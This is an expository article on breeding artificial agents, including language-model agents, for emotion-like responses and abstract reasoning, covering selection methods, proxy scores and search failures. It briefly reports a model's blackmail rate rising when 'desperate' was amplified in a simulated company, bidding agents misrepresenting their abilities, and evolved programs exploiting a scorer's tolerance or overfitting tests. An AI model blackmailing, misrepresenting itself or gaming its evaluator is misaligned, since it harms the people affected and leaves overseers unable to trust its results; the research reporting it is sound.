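# Selecting artificial agents for emotion-like responses or abstract reasoning: methods and failure modes

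## What selecting agents for a trait involves

Artificial evolution is a way to breed computer-controlled agents. An experimenter starts with a population of varied agents, lets them act in a simulated environment, copies some with small changes, deletes others, and repeats the cycle for many generations. The agents may be small neural networks that steer simulated animals, or language-model agents, whose behaviour comes from a large language model acting on written instructions.

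Suppose an experimenter wants agents that respond to danger as a frightened animal does. A mouse that has seen a hawk's shadow runs for its burrow, and after the shadow has gone it stays wary, leaves food alone and startles at noises it would otherwise ignore. There is no simple way to write a program that selects for this whole pattern of behavior, so the experimenter builds an avoidance test. Each agent forages in an arena that a simulated predator occasionally crosses, and the program counts the time steps it spends out of the predator's reach. The agents with the highest counts become the parents of the next generation. After two hundred generations, the average count has tripled. This example is invented, but real experiments have followed much the same plan.

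### The conditions for evolution by selection

The most cited statement of what evolution by selection requires is in the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population must differ in their traits (variation), those with different traits must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin pointed out that these conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on culturally as well as genetically. The conditions also don't require scarcity. For example, two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

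*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), corrects the wording of the heredity condition. Offspring must inherit the trait, but they need not inherit the reproductive success that came with it. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Godfrey-Smith also considers pure culling, where some types die off faster and nobody reproduces, and largely agrees with those who deny that this is evolution by natural selection. Deleting the slowest agents in the arena without letting the others reproduce raises the average speed but produces no new kinds of agent.

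*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how programmers supply each condition for evolution. A program copies an agent's genotype, the data structure that describes it, and randomly changes some elements of the copy. To make some agents reproduce more than others, the programmer either writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each agent, or lets the agents compete for limited resources in the simulated world, where only some last long enough to reproduce.

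*Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes an example in which 100 simulated animals, each with a small neural network, lived in a grid world with scattered food. At the end of their lives, the program ranked them by how much they had eaten. It then made five copies of each of the top 20, which brought the population back to 100, and randomly changed five connection weights in every copy.

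A language-model agent's genotype can be a piece of text. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before any task. Each round, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. In one market, an agent began with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one, so three wrong answers at the start were enough to bankrupt it. A new agent replaced each bankrupt agent, using a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

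Selection probably accounts for only part of that rise from 37% to 94%. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, which kept the same rewording but chose at random which agents left and which had offspring. Accuracy there rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs that change was not statistically significant, but they could not rule out that a model asked to vary a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, which helps with arithmetic. The selected populations still finished clearly ahead of the neutral ones, so selection had some effect.

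Software also makes it easy to lose variation, one of the conditions for evolution, because a computer can copy a file without error and no living thing can reproduce that exactly. Hintze (2026) concludes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that reproduces by copying its own weights exactly cannot evolve, because its copies don't vary.

### Selection across generations and learning within a life

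An agent may flee a predator because it inherited connections that make it flee, or because its connections changed after the predator caught it once. Nolfi and Floreano use the word "learning" only for the second kind of change, which happens within an individual during its life. Selection changes the make-up of the population without changing any individual. A learning agent also gets feedback through its sensors at every moment, while selection uses only one number for each agent's whole life.

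Selection and learning during an agent's life interact, sometimes in odd ways. In the food-finding experiment, agents in some populations also learned during life to predict what their sensors would register next. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents were born with, not the learned changes. Even so, these populations improved faster over the generations and reached higher scores than populations whose agents did not learn.

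An older model by Hinton and Nowlan, which Nolfi and Floreano explain, shows one way this can happen. A genotype has 20 genes, each of which switches a connection on or off, and only one of the roughly one million combinations improves fitness. Blind search has almost no chance of finding it. The model therefore lets some genes be undecided, and the individual tries settings for them at random during its life. An individual born with half its genes right and the other half undecided has a fair chance of finding the correct combination. If the fixed genes are correct, having fewer undecided ones lets it succeed sooner and gain more fitness, so selection gradually replaces undecided genes with correct fixed ones. Later generations are born with settings that earlier ones had to learn, even though learned changes are never written into the genotype. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Selection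 can also act on learning itself. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) reports that average learning time halved within ten generations, with no direct selection for speed.

Programmers can break the biological rule and let offspring inherit what their parents learned, which is called Lamarckian inheritance. In the mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), ordinary Darwinian selection can take arbitrarily long when individuals with the best behaviour are initially rare, because it can only spread what already exists. Inherited learning removes this dependence on how common those individuals are at the start. Other designs combine evolution with learning that happens within a lifetime. In one of the schemes compared in *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), crossover and mutation change the part of a cell's network that handles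 perception, while the part that makes decisions learns from reward during the cell's life.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classes the training of a language model as the development of one individual, even though its long series of small weight adjustments resembles evolution. Selection operates on whole trained models and their lineages, as developers modify some and abandon others. The arithmetic market involved only selection. Its agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so the population became far more accurate without any individual agent improving.

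A higher score on the avoidance test therefore has at least two possible explanations. The agents may be wary from birth, or they may learn to be wary after fewer encounters with the predator. An experimenter can distinguish the two by testing newborn agents with learning switched off.

### Capacity, proxy, criterion and display

The capacity is what the experimenter wants the agents to have, in this case an emotion-like response. This is an internal state that is triggered by events that matter to the agent, persists, and changes its behaviour broadly. The term does not imply that the agents feel anything. Nobody can measure the internal state directly in a thousand agents a minute, so the experimenter uses a proxy, a measurable feature that usually goes with the capacity. Time spent out of the predator's reach is a reasonable proxy because frightened animals keep away from predators.

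The selection criterion is whatever decides which agents leave copies. It is easy to confuse with the proxy, and in a flawless program the two would be the same. But if the program checks the predator's position only at every tenth time step, an agent that brushes past the predator between checks still gets full marks. The criterion is then "out of reach at every tenth step". Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which researchers discovered that they had asked for something quite different from what they intended.

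An agent can score well on avoidance without having anything like fear, even if the score is coded perfectly. It may do very well by circling the wall at top speed whether or not a predator is present, or by a simple reflex that turns it away whenever a sensor fires. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs (2026) distinguishes a fear state from a reflex. Both can take priority over other behaviour and push an animal towards or away from something, but fear also outlasts its trigger and varies in intensity from anxiety to panic. Fear also generalises, since a tiger, a man with a gun or the mere anticipation of either can set it off, and it can lead to hiding, running or fighting. The escape circuits of crayfish and squid lack most of these features of fear. They either fire or don't, and they produce one stereotyped movement.

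A count of safe time steps need not reflect any of these features. Adolphs also describes intermediate cases that a definition may not settle. The courtship rituals of birds, for example, persist and unfold in complex sequences, but they do not come in degrees and hardly generalise. Where to draw the line may be partly a matter of convention, so experimenters should decide which features count before looking at the results.

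A display is behaviour that leads an observer to credit an agent with a capacity or state, whether or not the agent has it. Suppose some of the agents crouch and tremble. A visitor will call them frightened, but the trembling may be a side effect of two motor signals that cancel each other out. If the program selects agents by the number of time steps they stay safe, the visitor's opinion doesn't affect the next generation, but if the visitor chooses which agents to copy, convincing trembling becomes part of the selection criterion.

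### Two senses of "emotion"

Much confusion about emotional machines arises because the word "emotion" is used in two senses. *Emotions* (Arbib and Fellous, 2004) separates emotional expression, which serves communication and social coordination, from emotion that organises behaviour by guiding action selection, attention and learning. Its examples show that a robot can have one without much of the other. The robot Kismet conveyed an emotional state to people through its face, gaze and voice. A six-legged robot with a controller modelled on the praying mantis had no such face, but fear drove it to avoid predators just as hunger drove it to pursue prey.

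In the proposed mechanism for the organising sense of emotion, a robot with many possible actions first commits to a mode, such as fleeing, and then picks an action within it, such as which way to run. A motivational system makes some functions more urgent and others less so, depending on the situation, and emotion lies in how these biases interact with slower, subtler computation. Committing early saves time, but an emotion can do harm when the rush into one mode overrides a more careful look at the options. The two senses of emotion connect when several robots work together, because a quick signal of which mode each is in helps them coordinate.

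Language models make the distinction harder to apply. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, and found that strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's behaviour. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, an effect that goes beyond emotional wording. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) reply that this still falls short of what fear does, because fear narrows attention and speeds decisions for a while, whereas every pass through the model has the same fixed structure.

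The central issue seems to be persistence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state held in persistent activity, although the model can retrieve earlier emotional content by attending to it in the text. It is debatable whether that counts as a lasting state or as rereading the text. Adolphs compares language models to the patient S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain. S.M. could describe fear well, yet handled snakes and did not acquire conditioned fear. The blackmail result suggests that the comparison does not fully hold, since the model's emotion concepts affect what it does as well as what it can describe.

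Neither sense settles whether a machine feels anything. Arbib and Fellous say that we have no criterion for attributing feelings to a robot. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2014) argues in *Coming to terms with fear* that the processes that give rise to conscious fear are distinct from the nonconscious ones that control defence, so organised defensive behaviour does not provide that criterion. Emotional expression does not provide it either, because, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes, emotionally fluent behaviour can occur without any lasting emotional agent behind it. The same work adds that researchers can study how internal states cause behaviour despite doubt about consciousness, which is the question a selection experiment can address.

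### Abstract reasoning and memorised answers

The same problem is easier to see with abstract reasoning, which means applying a relation or rule found in some cases to new cases that share no surface features with them. An agent might have to press one button when two shapes match and another when they differ. Ten shapes make 100 ordered pairs, so an agent can score perfectly by storing 100 answers. On pairs of new shapes, that agent can only guess, and it will be right about half the time if matches and mismatches are equally common. An agent that compares outlines will handle the new shapes but fail on pairs of musical tones. Only an agent that represents the relation "same" independently of shape will handle the tones too.

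Problems in the arithmetic market used new five-digit numbers every round, so an agent needed a working procedure rather than stored answers. But every problem had the same form, one product minus another, so success is little evidence that an agent can apply a relation to unlike material, as abstraction requires.

### Two meanings of "deceptive"

The word "deceptive" has two almost unrelated technical meanings in this field. In evolutionary computation, a problem is deceptive if rising scores lead away from the best solution, even though no agent is deceiving another. Suppose the best strategy in the arena is to run for a shelter in the far corner, but agents that run badly blunder into the predator and score worse than agents that freeze. Selection then fills the population with ever better freezers, and good runners never appear because their clumsy ancestors left no copies. Ge and Cheng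 use the word in this sense when they mention novelty search, a method that explores new behaviours without selecting for higher scores.

The other use concerns a misleading display, a signal that causes another agent or a human to believe something false. Animals produce these when they puff themselves up or mimic a poisonous species. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study of language models by Ying and others, in which agents bidding for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. Each agent rewrote its own instructions, so the change happened within the agent's lifetime, without selection in a population.

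More computing power will not close the gap between score and capacity. In Lo and Zhao's model, when the evaluation target is wrong, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while measured performance keeps improving. Experimenters can sometimes inspect the agents to see what changed as the score rose. The prompts that evolved in the arithmetic market are in English, and those in the accurate lineages included instructions to work step by step and double-check. The underlying model stayed the same throughout, so selection had found wording that made better use of an existing ability. The weights of a small network that has learned to avoid a predator are much harder to interpret.

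## How populations of agents are varied, scored and bred

In every generation, the experimenter builds each agent from its genotype, runs it, scores it and chooses parents. Building can be the slowest step. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes a study of early fish in which the genotype held only two numbers, the length of a robot tadpole's tail and the stiffness of its material. John Long's team scored the robots on how quickly and steadily they swam to a light. Because the team made every new tail by hand from gelatine, they managed three robots a generation for ten generations. By comparison, a study of cooperation among miniature robots used a population of 1,000 for 300 generations.

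### One generation by hand

Suppose each agent in the avoidance arena has a genotype of two numbers. Flight distance is how near the predator must come, in grid squares, before the agent runs. Hiding time is how many steps the agent stays still after the predator has gone. Each of five agents goes through one trial, and the program counts how many of its 100 time steps were safe. The scores are invented. The last two columns give each agent's average number of offspring under two common ways of choosing parents.

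| Agent | Flight distance | Hiding time | Score | Offspring, truncation | Offspring, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 70 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 90 | 2.5 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation selection keeps a fixed number of agents from the top of the ranking, here D and B. The program copies D (7, 2) unchanged, a precaution called elitism. Mutation adds one to some of the numbers, which gives (8, 2) from D, and (5, 4) and (6, 3) from B. Recombination combines D's flight distance with B's hiding time to give (7, 3). Average flight distance has risen from 3.6 to 6.6, and the new generation will probably score higher.

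Average hiding time has meanwhile dropped from 3.6 to 2.8. C, the only agent that stayed wary long after the danger had passed, left no offspring, so no agent now has its hiding time of 8. That lasting wariness is the part of the pattern closest to fear. If mutation changes hiding time by one step per generation, the population will need at least four generations to reach 8 again.

Tournament selection is less strict. For each offspring, the program draws two agents at random and makes the higher scorer the parent. Of the ten possible pairs, D wins four, B three, C two, A one and E none. C therefore has a 20% chance of parenting each offspring and a 67% chance of parenting at least one of the five.

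Breeders measure the strength of selection by the selection differential, the gap between the parents' average score and the population's. The population average is 56. Parents chosen by truncation average 80, a gap of 24, and parents chosen by two-agent tournaments average 73, a gap of 17. Drawing three agents per tournament widens the gap to 25 and cuts C's chance of having offspring to 41%. Drawing all five makes D the only parent. Stronger selection raises scores sooner but uses up the variation that later selection needs. Small populations also lose variants by chance, even when parents are chosen at random.

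### Evolving a network's wiring

For an agent with a neural network, the simplest genotype is a list of connection weights, with the wiring fixed in advance by the experimenter. Mutation adds a small random number to some of the weights. In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves the wiring as well. Its genotype lists every connection, and a mutation can add a connection or insert a neuron into an existing connection.

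Recombining networks is riskier when their structure also evolves. Two parents may do the same job with different parts of their networks, so combining them without matching those parts can give the child two copies of one component and none of another. NEAT therefore gives each new connection a serial number, which descendants inherit, and uses these numbers to match connections between the parents.

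Adding a neuron usually lowers a network's score until the new weights have had time to adjust. NEAT groups similar networks into species and divides each network's score by the size of its species, so an unusual design competes mostly with similar networks. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's pole-balancing test, a version without species needed about seven times as many evaluations as the full method.

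The wiring that evolves also depends on the score. In an experiment that Winfield reviews, Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved networks to recognise patterns on a simulated retina of eight pixels. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks. When the score also penalised connections, the networks evolved separate modules and adapted faster to new environments.

### Evolution strategies

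Evolution strategies, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, do without separate lineages. In the version now common for neural networks, there is a single current set of weights, and each generation consists of noisy copies of it. After scoring the copies, the program moves the current weights by this rule:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ F_i · ε_i

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and n is the number of noisy copies. For each copy i, the program draws a list of random numbers ε_i, one for each weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Copy i has the weights θ + σε_i, where the noise scale σ sets how much the weights vary from θ, and its score is F_i. The sum Σ runs over all n copies, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step.

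Suppose a network has one weight, θ = 2, and σ = 0.1. Two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 have weights 2.1 and 1.9. If they score 6 and 4, the sum of each score times its ε is 6 − 4 = 2, and multiplying by 1/(2 × 0.1) gives 10. This is the slope of the score, since changing the weight by 0.2 changed the score by 2. With α = 0.01, the weight moves to 2.1. A real network has many weights, and each copy changes them all at once, so the program needs many copies to separate the effect of each weight from the effects of the others.

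The rule adjusts θ to raise the average score of the whole cloud of copies around it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that this average changes smoothly with θ even if the score itself jumps, for instance between "caught" and "not caught". The method therefore works where the score has no usable derivative. Programmers often subtract the generation's mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation, so that the step size does not depend on the units of the score.

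### Evolved rewards, rivals and worlds without a score

An agent that learns during its life needs a signal to learn from. Its genotype can supply a reward function, a rule that turns experiences into a number the agent learns to increase. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes a 1991 design in which each agent was born with two networks. One chose actions and changed with learning, while the other evaluated situations to guide that learning and stayed fixed for life. Selection favours agents whose inborn evaluations teach them to survive. Some experiments on emotion-like responses use this scheme, but it takes a lot of computation because an agent must learn for a whole lifetime before the program can score its reward function once.

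In coevolution, agents are tested against each other. As predators improve, prey face a harder test, and vice versa, so the difficulty can keep rising without new tests from the experimenter. But this also makes scores hard to interpret. Prey that escape half of all attacks in both generation 10 and generation 500 may have improved greatly or not at all. To find out, experimenters need to test the late prey against stored early predators. Abrantes and colleagues also point out that a reward function that suits one stage of the contest may not suit the next.

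Whether the agents in a group are related also affects which behavior evolves. In the cooperation study with miniature robots, each robot's score depended on the tokens it brought to a nest. Small tokens were best for the individual, and large ones needed several robots to push. Winfield reports that groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to help with the large ones even though this lowered their own scores.

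Some simulated worlds have no fitness function. The agents in Bailey (2024), *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, need energy to move and grow, can starve or be eaten, and reproduce in pairs. Offspring inherit the coefficients of their reward function from the mother, who has already adjusted them based on her own experience, so inheritance is partly Lamarckian. Without any instruction to survive, the population gave up a harmful behaviour that its initial rewards encouraged. The experimenter does not have to define success in such a world, but loses control over what evolves. Someone who wants wary agents can add predators but cannot prevent the population from evolving faster breeding instead.

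### Language models as a source of variation

A language model can change a program or prompt in ways that still work, whereas random changes to the text nearly always break a program and mostly turn a prompt into gibberish. Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, compares two prompts on a batch of problems and overwrites the loser with a reworded version of the winner. It also evolves the instructions for rewording.

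AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, evolves programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts, a language model that modifies some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the results. Only correct, high-scoring programs return to the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

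*FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) writes one step of such a search as x_{t+1} ~ G(· | C(D_t)). Here D_t is the database of programs and scores after t steps, C selects what to show the language model, including a parent program, other examples, their scores and notes on earlier attempts, and G is the model, which writes the next program x_{t+1}. Biological mutation uses none of this information. A language model that has read the scores and error messages may improve a program without any help from selection, so a rising score is weaker evidence that selection is working than it is in a population of small networks.

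Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much evolutionary search adds by comparing the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two simpler baselines. In the first baseline, a model wrote many programs independently and the experimenters kept the best. In the second, the model also saw a random sample of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its result on any single problem may be luck. Restating one problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions improved the best bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for all three methods, more than any of them had gained by searching the original version.

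Gideoni and colleagues also evolved scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a language model, to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning scaffolds lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on new questions and did worse than a majority vote over repeated answers. The new questions were probably harder, but the majority vote lost only about five points on them. The scores were noisy, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Agent D's score of 90 in the arena may also have been lucky, since it came from a single trial. One remedy that takes little computation is to retest only the top fifth of candidates more thoroughly. With this change, plus a comparison of whole distributions instead of averages, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

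*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined what improves during 121 such runs, across four systems and 16 tasks. The most frequent kind of edit only tuned numerical settings. For each of 15 intermediate programs from mathematical tasks, the researchers gave an ordinary tuning algorithm 24 trials. Tuning equalled or beat the result of the full evolutionary run for 13 of them. Much of the late progress on these tasks was therefore parameter adjustment, for which evolving a population of programs uses more computation than necessary. On programming contests, two of the four systems also overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, meaning that gains on the public test did not carry over to a held-out test.

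The price of these searches has fallen sharply. FrugalEvo uses a strong model to propose strategies and a cheap one to write the code. On the standard problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, it reached 2.63599 for $0.55, where multi-agent systems cost about $50. (Its best packing, which cost $1.68, gained a little by enlarging circles within the scoring program's error tolerance, a small example of the loopholes discussed later.) *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) found that most progress comes early in a run and that cheap models can make a good share of it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten packing records for $28 from a single script with no database of programs. This fits Gideoni and colleagues' finding that much of the machinery is optional.

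### Evolution strategies on large models

The update rule for evolution strategies also works on language models themselves. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to adjust every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, with only 30 noisy copies per step. They saved memory by storing only the random seed used to generate each copy's noise. The method doesn't need backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how each weight contributed to an error.

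Qiu and colleagues used a task called Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Their method raised the score of a Qwen model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes a model's better-than-average answers more likely.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, dispute this advantage. In their tests, GRPO beat evolution strategies on seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by a few points. Results for one small Llama model on Countdown suggest that the disagreement comes from how well each team got GRPO to work. With evolution strategies, the model reached similar scores in the two studies, 16.8% in the first and 15.2% in the second, but with GRPO it reached at most 14.5%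 in the first and 37.6% in the second.

The more serious objection is that evolution strategies can weaken a model's other abilities. Abdi and colleagues found that a model's performance on an older test of common sense kept falling after its Countdown score had levelled off. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model on four tasks in turn. Its general-knowledge score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies, but was 78.3% after training with GRPO. Its ability to follow instructions, however, improved slightly with evolution strategies and declined with GRPO.

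Hoy and colleagues propose a process similar to genetic drift. Most combinations of weight changes hardly affect the task score, so the score doesn't constrain them, and noise from using a limited number of copies moves the weights at random. Theory predicts that the squared distance due to this drift grows as α²dT/n, where d is the number of weights, T is the number of steps, and α and n are the learning rate and number of copies as before. Evolution strategies did move the model's weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. Using more copies or fewer steps reduces the drift. Sarkar and colleagues simplified the structure of the noise, which sped up training about a hundredfold and made it practical to use more than a million copies per step.

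Evolution strategies are appealing for agents that act over many steps because they score each altered set of weights on the whole episode. Reinforcement learning has to estimate which actions earned the final reward, and that estimate gets noisier as the number of actions grows. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy to raise a 27-billion-weight model's success rate on web tasks from 29.47% to 36.16%. Their direct comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive. Evolution strategies led by 12.5 percentage points on the longest Sudoku puzzles, but that is a difference of four puzzles in a test set of 32.

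Scoring whole episodes also makes it possible to select agents by how separate pieces of their behaviour relate to each other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a model's answer together with its separate reply about what it knows. A score for an emotion-like response would likewise have to cover both the alarming event and the agent's behaviour long afterwards.

### When the search stalls or goes astray

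Selection works only if agents' scores differ. If the predator catches every agent in the first generation immediately, they all score zero and the choice of parents is random. To prevent this, the experimenter could start with a slow predator and speed it up over the generations. The smallest model in the study by Qiu and colleagues had a similar problem, as it initially solved only 0.1% of Countdown problems. GRPO raised that to 0.5% at best, because it had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Evolution strategies reached 14.4%, perhaps because changing the weights directly produced answers the original model would rarely have given.

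A population can also become uniform before any of its members is good, which researchers call premature convergence. Recombining near-identical parents produces nothing new, and mutation explores only their immediate surroundings. Program evolution has a related problem. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a typical run were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Weaker selection helps to preserve variety. Dividing the population into islands, subpopulations that only occasionally exchange members, also helps because it prevents one successful lineage from quickly taking over. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines islands with a scheduler that has the language model generate more alternatives at once when progress stops.

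Neither remedy is enough when a higher score doesn't mean an agent is closer to a solution. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they used NEAT to evolve a network that controlled a simulated robot in a maze. Fitness was how close to the goal the robot finished. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends lay near the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Selecting for closeness solved this maze in only 3 of 40 runs, no better than random selection, which solved it in 4.

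### Rewarding difference

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores a robot by how far its finishing point lies from those of other robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here x is the robot's finishing point, and μ_1 to μ_k are the k nearest finishing points among the current population and an archive of past robots. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there scores low, so selection favours robots that finish elsewhere. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. In the easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations and selection on closeness about 56,000.

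The maze suited novelty search because walls enclosed it and a robot's finishing point is only two coordinates, so robots could exhaust the uninteresting places fairly soon. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering ever farther into empty space, and novelty search lost its advantage. Bailey also warns that a population may abandon behaviour that helps it survive just because it is no longer new.

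Quality-diversity methods select for competence as well as difference. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The program picks an agent from the grid at random, mutates it, tests the offspring, and finds the cell that matches the offspring's behaviour. If the cell is empty or holds an agent with a lower score, the offspring takes the cell. Agents compete only with others that behave similarly, so a mediocre type can survive long enough to produce better descendants.

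If the axes were flight distance and hiding time, agent C would stay in the arena's population despite its score of 60, because no other agent hides for nearly as long. The choice of axes determines which differences are preserved. AlphaEvolve can sort its programs by features such as length and complexity, which preserves both long and short programs but doesn't protect other differences. If the arena's axes were speed and body size, the grid could fill with high-scoring agents of every build, none of which stays wary after the predator leaves.

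## Turning a capacity into something that can be scored

Selection for safe time steps removed the only agent in the arena with lasting wariness. A different criterion would have kept it. Experimenters can score behaviour, build a world in which the capacity should help agents survive, measure what happens inside the agents, or have people pick the parents or supply examples of the behaviour they want.

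### Three scores for fear

The simplest behavioural score for fear is the agent's average distance from the predator over a trial of T steps:

F₁ = (1/T) · Σ d_t

Here d_t is the distance in grid squares at step t. The score assumes that agents keep their distance because they have noticed the predator. An agent with no predator sensor can score highly by walking to the corner farthest from the predator's usual route and staying there.

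A second score is survival time:

F₂ = number of steps before the agent dies, up to T

This assumes that agents survive because of fear. If the predator detects only movement, an agent that sits still from birth and lives off its starting energy may survive the whole trial without responding to a threat.

The third score measures how behaviour changes after the threat has gone, which comes closer to the definition of an emotion-like response:

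F₃ = m_before − m_after

The first term is the share of the 20 steps before the predator arrives in which the agent moves, and the second is the same share for the 20 steps after the predator leaves. Suppose the five agents in the earlier table move at every step except when hiding. Agent C hides for 8 of the 20 steps after the predator leaves, so it moves in the other 12 and scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. E scores 0.2, B 0.15, D 0.1 and A 0.05. Truncation selection would now breed from C and E instead of D and B, even though E spent 80 of its 100 steps within the predator's reach.

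An agent without fear can score highly on all of these measures. One that eats until it is full and then rests gets the maximum score of 1 if it happens to be full when the predator leaves. The experimenter can correct for this by running every agent a second time without a predator and subtracting the second score from the first. But an agent with a simple timer that stops it for 20 steps after each sighting still scores 1. The timer's effect persists, but it changes only movement, whereas a frightened mouse also leaves food alone and startles easily. With the two-number genotype in the table, selection on F₃ could produce only a longer timer.

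### Rewarding the outcome or the steps

The experimenter could add points for ignoring food, startling at noises and choosing sheltered routes. Each new term rules out some unafraid agents, but it also specifies more of the response in advance. With enough terms, the fitness function describes the behaviour the experimenter had in mind, and evolution only finds an agent that matches it.

A score based only on the outcome doesn't specify how an agent must solve the task. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved animats, simulated animals with very small networks, to get as far as possible through a maze. A signal in each doorway showed whether the next door lay to the right. The signal vanished when the animat left the doorway, so the animat needed memory to use it, but the score measured only progress through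 the maze.

Two of the 64 runs evolved different solutions. One network stored each signal as it came and reached 88% of the maximum score, compared with 93% for a controller written by hand. The other defaulted to a door on the left, changed that setting only when a signal pointed right, and reached 74%. Both networks reset their memory once the animat was moving along the wall, and used the state of the motors to keep it going the same way. A score based on whether the network held the signal in memory until the next door would have penalised both solutions.

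Selecting on outcome scores can also produce organisation that nobody specified. Winfield describes a study of robot swarms in which selecting for the group's success at retrieving items was enough to produce a division of labour. The experimenters did not define any subtasks.

The weakness of an outcome score is that selecting on it does little to remove behavior that barely affects the score. Bryant (2006), in *Evolving Visibly Intelligent Behavior for Embedded Game Agents*, evolved neural networks to control five Roman legions defending three cities in a strategy game. Every turn, each barbarian added 100 points to the pillage total if it was in a city and one point if it was in the countryside. Selection for low pillage produced teams in which three legions guarded the cities and two hunted barbarians. When Bryant added a fourth city halfway through a game, one of the hunters became a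 guard. But the guards also kept stepping in and out of their cities for no apparent reason, a habit that persisted because it did little harm to the score.

A small penalty for each move might have stopped that. Bryant objects that complex behaviour would need many such penalties, and that choosing and tuning them could be as much work as writing the behaviour by hand. Rewards for intermediate steps are perhaps more useful as a temporary aid. In shaping, a practice borrowed from animal training, the experimenter first rewards rough approximations and then raises the standard, much like starting with a slow predator and speeding it up. Shaping still builds in the designer's view of which approximations lead to the solution.

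### A world in which the capacity should pay

The worlds without a fitness function described earlier use implicit selection, in which survival and reproduction replace a score. The main argument for implicit selection is that experimenters may not know which internal features make up a capacity, and may reward the wrong ones. For example, it is often easier to describe a situation where fear would be useful than to say what fear consists of.

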